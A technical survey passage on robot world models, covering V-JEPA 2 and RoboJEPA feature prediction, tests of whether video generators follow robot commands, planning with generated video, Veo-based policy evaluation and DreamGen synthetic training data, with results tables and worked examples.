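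## Predicting features instead of pixels: V-JEPA 2

FRED and DreamFree learn to predict the internal features of a video generator, so they still need a generator in training. Other researchers train a model to predict features from the start, without a generator. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. The main advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

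### LeCun's objection to generating pixels

In *Sora Not Sorry*, Landymore quotes LeCun's response to OpenAI's hopes for Sora as a world simulator. LeCun said that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure".

Predicting pixels is wasteful because most of them are irrelevant to the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what other cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. A pixel loss penalises errors in the leaves as well as the cars. LeCun also thinks generation fails because the world is only partly predictable. In his slides, LeCun (2025) argues that a model should represent several possible futures, but that probability distributions over data as complex as video are intractable.

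Yann LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each part of a video into features, which are lists of numbers that describe it, and a predictor network predicts the features of one part from those of another. Because the two networks learn together, the encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted from the rest of the video.

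The argument about uncertainty now looks weak. A denoising generator only draws samples, so it never has to calculate the probability of a video. The robot models built on V-JEPA 2 output a single prediction, which may be a compromise between several possible futures. LeCun's proposal includes an extra variable to represent these alternatives, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a probabilistic version of JEPA has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

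The argument that predicting pixels is wasteful is stronger, but much of the training has already been done. Companies have trained large video generators for other purposes, and robotics teams can build on them, as DreamZero's developers did. Models such as Simple-WAM also use a generator's features without finishing the picture. But a finished picture lets people check the plan, and *From Generation to Simulation* identifies the lack of readable output as JEPA's main drawback.

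### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

V-JEPA 2 learns from video without captions or robot commands. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which works as follows:

1. Software cuts a clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. The encoder turns the remaining patches into features.
3. The predictor receives these features, along with markers for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the missing features.
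4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to produce the correct features.
5. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and correct features of the missing patches.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta_y$ marks the missing positions, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences.

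This loss has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every patch the same features. The predictor would then always be right, but the features would be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse.

V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against it. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that training adjusts the predictor and the first encoder to match the target but does not adjust the target to match them. The second encoder instead follows the first one slowly, with its weights updated by

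$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.999, each update would move the second encoder 0.1% of the way towards the first. The first encoder therefore can't quickly lower its loss by making its targets easier. Constant features would still give zero loss, so these safeguards make collapse unlikely in practice but do not rule it out.

The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. To test whether its features helped predict the future, Assran and colleagues trained a small network that used them to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among the network's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which had eight billion parameters.

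### Adding the robot's actions

V-JEPA 2 can fill in a missing part of a video, but it can't take a robot's commands into account. The Meta team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from DROID. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

For each frame, the predictor receives the features and seven numbers that give the gripper's position, rotation and opening. It also receives the action, which is the change in those numbers by the next frame, a quarter of a second later. From these inputs, it learns to predict the next frame's features. It is also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output, which makes it less sensitive to its own errors. The training clips included failures and had no labels for the task or whether the robot succeeded.

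The features describe each frame with 360,448 numbers (256 patches with 1,408 each), more than the 196,608 pixel values in the original frame. The predictor still saves time because it produces all these numbers in one pass instead of many denoising steps.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into goal features $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to them:

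$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert P(a_{1:T}; s_t, z_t) - z_g\rVert_1$$

Here $z_t$ denotes the features of the current frame, $s_t$ is the state of the gripper, and $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

### One round of the search

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples random actions, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. Suppose the goal picture shows the gripper six centimetres to the right of its current position. The planner has no direct measurement of that distance, so it samples six sideways moves from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the predictor estimates the result of each.

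| Move (cm, right is positive) | Difference from goal features | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 13 | No |
| −3 | 9 | No |
| 1 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | Yes |

The three best moves have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the robot draws the next round of moves from a normal distribution with those values. After several rounds, the moves cluster around 6. The robot makes the average move, takes a new picture and starts the search again.

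In the real experiments, each action had seven numbers instead of one. The planner tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. The predictions only need to be roughly right, because the robot plans again after every move. In one test, the best-scoring move pointed in the right direction but was about half as long as it should have been.

The search looked only one step ahead, so it always chose the move that immediately made the scene look most like the goal. This works for reaching a point, but a robot that has to put a mug on a shelf must first fetch the mug. For pick-and-place tasks, the team therefore supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, which took almost five minutes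 of computation in total. By supplying the pictures, the team did part of the planning itself, whereas UniPi and CoT-VLA have to generate their own.

### Results on real arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a policy that also accepts goal pictures. Octo had been trained on over a million demonstrations before they fine-tuned it on DROID. In the second laboratory, they also ran the same kind of search with an early version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, also fine-tuned on DROID. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

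| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

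Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, so one pick-and-place attempt lasted over an hour. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that V-JEPA 2-AC was 15 times faster per action. The difference per prediction is much larger because Cosmos tried only 80 candidates per round. This works out at 0.3 seconds per candidate for Cosmos, compared with 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

This is good evidence that searching with a slow generator is impractical, but weaker evidence that predicted frames are less useful than predicted features, because Cosmos had only a tenth as many candidates to choose from. The two planners also measured closeness to the goal differently. Each compared the prediction and the goal picture in its own model's encoding. Cosmos's encoding is designed to reproduce images, so a change in lighting might count for as much as a change in the gripper's position. V-JEPA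 2's features may just measure closeness to the goal better. A robot can also use a video generator without any search, as DreamZero does.

V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the predictor had little evidence of which way a command would move the arm. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Surprise at impossible events

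A model that outputs features produces no videos to judge, so Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested the original V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should be impossible. They showed the model pairs of videos that were alike except that one broke a physical rule. In one rule-breaking video, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out.

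As each video plays, the model predicts the features of the upcoming frames, and the encoder then computes the features of the actual frames. The distance between the two is the model's "surprise". The model passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video than for the possible one, so random guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels instead of features, and two language models that take video as input did little better than an untrained network. Even a V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. However, V-JEPA did much better on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape than on tests of how they interact. On GRASP, its results for collisions and for solid objects passing through each other were not significantly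 better than an untrained network's.

Garrido and colleagues credit the success to predicting in a learned feature space. But VideoMAEv2 was a weak comparison because it never learned to predict the future and had different training data. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) later found that Cosmos nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. They also built a harder benchmark, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

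| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2 had the best score on IntPhys 2, but that score was still close to chance. Part of the problem may be limited memory rather than a poor understanding of physics. The V-JEPA models process only a few seconds of video at a time, and once the frames showing the ball leave the input, a model can't detect that the ball has vanished. Either way, the 98% score on IntPhys evidently depended on that benchmark's short, simple scenes.

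### RoboJEPA and the effect of scale

In October 2026, Meta researchers published *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), a much larger successor to V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained predictors with up to eight billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on. They used the newer V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder and kept it frozen.

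They found that the prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ along a curve:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of added compute would remove. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the larger ones. The largest models' errors are already near $E$, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend more on new and varied data than on size.

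In simulation, moving the gripper to a target took about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and doing so while holding an object took about three times as many. Avoiding an obstacle took about $10^{21}$, and no model could push an object towards a target with less than about $10^{22}$. Contact between objects was the hardest part, as it was for the video generators and in the surprise tests. Larger models did not reliably avoid obstacles better until the team trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

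On a real Franka arm, RoboJEPA received only one picture, which showed the finished task. The team also ran two Physical Intelligence VLAs with written instructions.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues treat the VLAs as a reference point rather than a fair comparison. The VLAs may have scored low on lifting because verbs such as "lift" are rare in DROID, a problem that a goal picture avoids. On pick-and-place, the task closest to useful work, π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA. RoboJEPA also scored well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65 to 80% on that task, despite being far larger. The trials differed in other ways, but the two extra pictures probably helped V-JEPA 2-AC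 a lot.

Planning several steps ahead still takes RoboJEPA a few seconds, even when it spreads the work over several graphics processors.

RoboJEPA partly addresses the difficulty of inspecting predicted features by training a separate diffusion model to turn them into video. In these videos, larger predictors produced clearer contact between the gripper and objects. But the decoder fills in three of every four frames itself, so a convincing grasp in the video doesn't prove that the predictor predicted the grasp correctly.

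### Smaller models and hybrids

LeCun now pursues feature prediction at his company AMI Labs. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that the company is building general models that predict the next state, instead of the next word, to run physical systems. Gamble describes a plan, but LeCun also worked on a much smaller model with measured results. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slowly updated encoder with a second loss term that pushes the features towards a bell-shaped distribution, which they can't have if they are the same for every input. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pretrained networks and remains competitive with them on simple control tasks.

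Other groups add feature prediction to models that output actions directly and so don't need the search. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes two ways to do this. VLA-JEPA trains a VLA to forecast future features, while JEPA-VLA feeds features from a frozen video encoder into an existing VLA. An improvement from JEPA-VLA would show that the features describe the present scene well, but not that predicting the future helps the robot. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a future predictor and an action network together on top of a frozen V-JEPA encoder, to test whether a world action model needs a video generator as its base.

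*LeWAM* (2026) keeps the search but starts it from better guesses. One model learns both to output actions and to predict their results, so it can act immediately or propose several actions and compare their predicted outcomes. RoboJEPA doesn't learn to output actions, so its search has to start from random movements, most of which would take the gripper nowhere near the mug.

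## Using generated video to compare, test and train robot actions

RoboJEPA chooses a movement by predicting the features each candidate would lead to. A video generator that takes robot commands as input can be used the same way, but it predicts images, which people and vision-language models can judge directly. Developers use these generators to compare actions before a robot moves, to test a robot model before deployment and to produce training data.

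A simulator of this kind is useful only if the video follows the command, even when the command is bad. If the gripper is going to close two centimetres to the left of a mug, the video has to show it missing the mug, because showing the mug rise anyway would make the mistake look like a good choice.

### Commands that no expert would give

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test of whether video generators follow robot commands. A generator receives the camera images and a sequence of commands for a simulated two-armed robot, and the RoboTwin simulator runs the same commands to show what should happen. Some of the 1,750 command sequences come from expert demonstrations. The others are expert commands replayed from a different starting scene, expert commands with small changes, commands from a trained policy, and valid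 commands sampled from a much wider range of movements.

An inverse dynamics model then estimates the gripper's position $p$ and rotation $R$ in every frame of both videos. On the simulator's own videos, its estimates are off by an average of 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees. The distance between generated frame $i$ and true frame $j$ is

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{w_p^2\,\lVert \hat p_i-p_j\rVert^2+w_R^2\,\angle(\hat R_i,R_j)^2}$$

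where the weights $w_p$ and $w_R$ put rotation on the same scale as distance. The test lets frames match slightly early or late, and averages $d$ over the matched pairs to give the path error. A clip also has to pass four visual checks, for example that the gripper is visible and the arm hasn't broken apart. A clip that fails any of them gets a fixed error of 300 millimetres.

Six generators trained only on expert demonstrations followed actions less accurately when the commands came from outside the demonstrations. The path error rose by 10 to 35 millimetres, and the error including visual failures rose by 22 to 48 millimetres. Increases of this size are enough to make a gripper miss a mug's handle. Across 40 clips, the measure agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how well the video followed the action (rank correlation −0.83). But it tracks the gripper, so a clip could score well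 if the gripper moved correctly, even if a mug rose with it without being touched.

### Why successful demonstrations teach false success

In expert demonstrations, the gripper closes once it is around the handle, and then the mug rises. A model could fit these clips by learning that a mug rises when closed fingers hold it and move up, or equally well by learning that a mug rises soon after a gripper reaches it. The two rules give different predictions only when the gripper misses, which the demonstrations don't show.

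If experts always took the same action $a$ in a given situation $o$, the data would satisfy

$$p(o' \mid o, a) = p(o' \mid o)$$

where $o'$ is what happens next. A model could then ignore the command completely without increasing its training loss. Real demonstrations vary, so the models do learn to follow ordinary commands, but they have little reason to learn what happens after a bad one. In one of the examples from Chen and colleagues, a policy's commands failed to pick up a cup in the simulator. Given the same commands, the generator showed the robot lifting the cup and emptying it into a bin.

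### Nine ways to feed in an action

A weak connection between the commands and the video network could also cause such failures. To test this, the team trained nine versions of the generator Wan2.2 on both expert and non-expert commands. The versions differed only in how they received the commands. Six received them as numbers, and three received drawings of the gripper's path as each camera would see it.

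| How the action enters | Path error (mm) | Clips passing visual checks | Extra computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added to the image features | 32.0 | 96.4% | 0.04 |
| Numbers mixed into the denoising-time signal | 33.0 | 97.9% | 4.93 |
| Numbers that rescale and shift features in every layer | 13.7 | 98.6% | 0.09 |
| Separate attention to the numbers | 30.2 | 97.9% | 0.82 |
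| Numbers included in the video's own attention | 33.2 | 98.6% | 1.27 |
| Numbers in place of an extra frame | 23.9 | 97.9% | 69.39 |
| Drawn path stacked on the video input | 34.2 | 98.6% | under 0.01 |
| Drawn path added inside some layers | 33.8 | 97.1% | 7.61 |
| Drawn path as extra frames | 31.8 | 97.1% | 520.90 |

Rescaling and shifting the features in every layer produced less than half the path error of most other methods and added almost no computation. The versions passed the visual checks about equally often, so judging the clips by visual quality would not have revealed the difference in path error.

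Chen and colleagues combined this method with two additional training losses in a model called WorldSync. One loss makes a temporary helper network read the arm's future positions from the video network's internal features. The other uses pairs of clips, $A$ and $B$, that start from the same scene but follow different commands. Both start from the same noise $x_0$, which cancels when one target velocity is subtracted from the other:

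$$L=\big\lVert \big[v_\theta(x_0,0\mid a^A)-v_\theta(x_0,0\mid a^B)\big]-\big(x_1^A-x_1^B\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The model therefore has to predict how changing the command changes the video. If it ignored the command, it would output the same velocity for both commands, and the loss would penalise it for the whole difference between the clips.

On ten tasks, the path error fell from 31.4 millimetres with expert data to 20.4 with broader data, and to 13.8 when both losses were added. Broader data also improved all six other generators. WorldSync's lead over them is less certain. In the full comparison, DreamDojo's overall error was 23.7 millimetres after training on the broader data, compared with 23.4 for WorldSync without extra robot pretraining. Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the path more closely than either, but 11% of its clips failed the visual checks.

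### When a policy learns from a simulator's mistakes

Chen and colleagues first saw the practical effect when they reproduced VLAW, a method that trains a policy partly on its own attempts inside a world model. They used the world model Ctrl-World and a task that involves rotating a QR code. The policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round of training and to 14% after two.

Keeping only the attempts that look successful can make this worse. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and the simulator shows every real success correctly but also shows 30% of failures as successes. About 23% of the attempts kept for training would then be movements that don't work. If training on them lowers the real success rate to 20%, that share rises to 55% in the next round.

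The team therefore added two filters, one for apparent progress on the task and one for whether the motion in the video matched the commands. Only 11 to 18% of the generated attempts passed both. It then compared policies trained with WorldSync to policies trained with a version of Ctrl-World that had learned only from expert demonstrations.

| Task | Before | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
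| Simulation: empty a cup into a bin | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Real: stack cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Real: pack and tape a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Real: move bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Real: put pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Each real-world result comes from 25 trials, too few to say much about a single task. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials before this training, 61 with Ctrl-World and 78 with WorldSync, so WorldSync's advantage is probably real. However, WorldSync had both broader training data and a different design, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Better policies also don't prove that a simulator follows commands, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, generated clips might help just by adding visual variety.

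### Choosing an action with World Action Planner

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, use generated video to check and improve a plan before the robot carries it out. To put a can in a basket, the system works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, proposes steps such as "move", "grasp" and "release". It marks each target position in several camera images, and software works out where that point is in space.
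2. A controller turns the target into robot commands, and the world model generates a video of the result.
3. The vision-language model looks for problems in the video. If the can would hit the basket's rim, it raises the target, and the controller computes new commands.
4. The system tries nearby positions or gripper angles, generates a video for each, and asks the vision-language model to rank the outcomes.
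5. The robot carries out the best candidate.

Sometimes a position's value becomes clear only later. For example, two positions above a mug can look equally good even though a grasping policy would succeed from only one of them. In these cases, the system also generates video of what the grasping policy would do next from each position and compares the final frames.

The most informative comparison is with the same planner run without the generated outcomes. This baseline used the same vision-language model, controller and grasping policy, and its prompt included warnings about common failures such as collisions.

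| Test | Trials per method | Without generated outcomes | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 250 | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Objects in new positions | 300 | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 100 | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real arm | 40 | 10.0% | 65.0% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. On four of the tasks that each combine two familiar tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 55.5% when the system could correct its first proposal, to 64% when it also compared nearby candidates, and to 72% when it looked ahead to the grasp.

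For the real arm, Zhang and colleagues adapted the world model using ten failed attempts to place a green can. The robot then succeeded in 70% of trials with the green can and 60% with a purple can that was not in those attempts. π0.5 never succeeded, even after fine-tuning on the same ten recordings. Failed attempts are poor examples for a policy to imitate, but a world model can learn from them what happens when an action fails, which successful demonstrations don't show.

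The planner's world model receives commands as drawings of the arm's skeleton, seen from each camera. Zhang and colleagues found that this gave more accurate frames than numerical inputs, including the layer-by-layer method that performed best in Chen and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different drawings and measures. A drawing of the whole arm shows roughly where the arm's pixels belong, so a pixel comparison may favour it. Chen and colleagues drew only the gripper's path and measured the gripper's movement.

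Zhang and colleagues also tested the skeleton drawings without comparing pixels. They had the vision-language model pick the best of several candidates twice, once from generated videos and once from true simulator videos. The two choices matched in 78 to 90% of cases with the skeleton model and in 44 to 64% with Ctrl-World. Matching choices can still be bad, since the vision-language model may make the same mistake both times.

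Planning is slow, so the system does it only at the start of each subtask. One second of video takes about 17 seconds to generate, and comparing nearby candidates can take two to three minutes.

### How a search finds the errors

Even small errors in a simulator can mislead a search. If the predicted value of every action is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the simulator might undervalue the best action and overvalue a worse one, each by $\varepsilon$, so the search can choose an action up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate. Trying more candidates doesn't remove this error. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a video can be accurate almost everywhere and still reverse the ranking of actions by showing a single contact that wouldn't happen.

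More candidates can even increase the risk. Imagine that every candidate would really fail, but the simulator falsely shows success 2% of the time, independently for each. The chance of at least one false success is

$$1-(1-0.02)^N$$

This is 11% for six candidates and 87% for a hundred. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found an error of this kind through training when it learned to stop simulated monsters from firing.

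World Action Planner limits the danger by testing a few sensible candidates instead of many random ones. Good proposals also seem to matter more than perfect prediction. Zhang and colleagues compared it with VLMPC, which samples actions at random around a proposal. They gave VLMPC true simulator outcomes instead of generated video. With 16 samples, VLMPC succeeded in 46% of trials on combined tasks and 50% with objects in new positions, compared with 72% and 82% for World Action Planner with six. The two performed about equally on new tasks.

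### Testing Gemini Robotics inside Veo

Finding out which version of a robot model is better takes hundreds of trials on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran these trials in generated video instead. They fine-tuned the company's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to turn planned robot poses into matching views from four cameras. The robot model receives the generated views and outputs its next commands, and Veo generates the result. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

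The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then ran the same tests on real two-armed robots. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but they ranked the versions accurately. To measure ranking errors, the team used

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\;V_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of version $i$, and $V_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts versions $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three versions really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It has swapped the last two, which differ by 0.1, so the measure is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The predictions are far too low, but a developer would still pick the right version.

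The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest version, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though that correlation is imprecise because there were so few conditions. The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often reached for a more familiar banana.

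This is good evidence that generated video can rank versions of one model on short tasks, but weaker evidence that it can rank models with different designs, which may fail in ways that Veo simulates less well. Because the predicted rates are low, a developer can't use them to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to deploy.

For safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot acts. Told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. A real robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated both scenes with props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses. Engineers can check a predicted hazard on a real robot, but they have nothing to check when a hazard never appears in the video.

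### Why long predictions go wrong

Eight seconds is short for a household task. Choromanski and colleagues list generating consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem, along with simulating contact between small objects. In one of their clips, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Mei and colleagues also report that video models have particular trouble following instructions in long videos.

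Errors that carry over from one generated piece of video to the next can also grow. Let $e_k$ be the error after $k$ pieces, $\varepsilon$ the new error that each piece adds, and $\lambda$ the factor by which the existing error grows:

$$e_{k+1}=\lambda e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad e_H=\varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^H-1}{\lambda-1}$$

If each one-second piece adds two millimetres of error and existing errors don't grow ($\lambda=1$), the total error after eight seconds is 16 millimetres. If existing errors grow by half with each piece, the total is 16 millimetres after four seconds and 99 after eight. Contact can make the error grow much more suddenly, since a gripper that is a few millimetres off may miss the mug.

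In a simulated test, the robot model also reacts to the generated frames, so an error in a frame changes its next command. DreamZero avoids much of this problem by replacing its predicted frames with real ones after every chunk, but a test run entirely in generated video has no real frames to correct it.

### DreamGen: training data from generated video

A team at NVIDIA and several universities used generated video to teach a robot behaviours that no one had demonstrated on it. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, reversed the order of video and action. Their generator receives a first frame and a written instruction, and the commands come afterwards:

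1. The team fine-tunes a video generator, usually Wan2.1, on recordings of the robot.
2. The generator produces videos of the robot carrying out new instructions.
3. An inverse dynamics model infers the commands between frames.
4. A robot policy trains on the videos and the inferred commands.

UniPi also turned generated video into commands, but while the robot waited, whereas DreamGen does this before deployment, so slow generation doesn't delay the robot. The video doesn't have to match commands given in advance, because the commands are inferred from it. Physically impossible clips are still a problem, as they were for UniPi, because the policy would learn the movements inferred from them.

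In the main experiment, the generator and the inverse dynamics model were trained on 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking up and placing objects. The team then generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours and trained the GR00T N1 policy on those alone. Its average success was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% when it was trained on the real pick-and-place recordings.

The baseline's 11.2% includes partial credit, such as half a point for picking up a bottle without pouring. The baseline scored zero on eight of the behaviours, and DreamGen averaged 42% on those. DreamGen's scores varied widely, with 90% for hitting a keyboard, 55% for using a vacuum cleaner and 10% for closing a lunchbox. In rooms that did not appear in the robot recordings, the average over 13 tasks rose from zero to 28.5%, though someone still had to photograph each new scene to give the generator its first frame.

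These results look surprisingly good compared with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose robots could almost never carry out the actions shown in generated videos of unfamiliar tasks. Part of the difference may be that their robot followed a single video generated from the opening scene. A DreamGen policy learns from 50 videos of each behaviour and then reacts to live camera images, so it can correct some errors. The robots, tasks and scoring also differed.

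Generated videos also helped with familiar tasks when real demonstrations were scarce. Most tasks had only 10 to 13 real recordings, and adding generated ones raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on the humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheap SO-100 arm. In the RoboCasa simulation, success kept rising as Jang and colleagues added generated data, but each further gain required multiplying the amount of data. A policy trained only on generated videos succeeded in 20.6% of RoboCasa trials.
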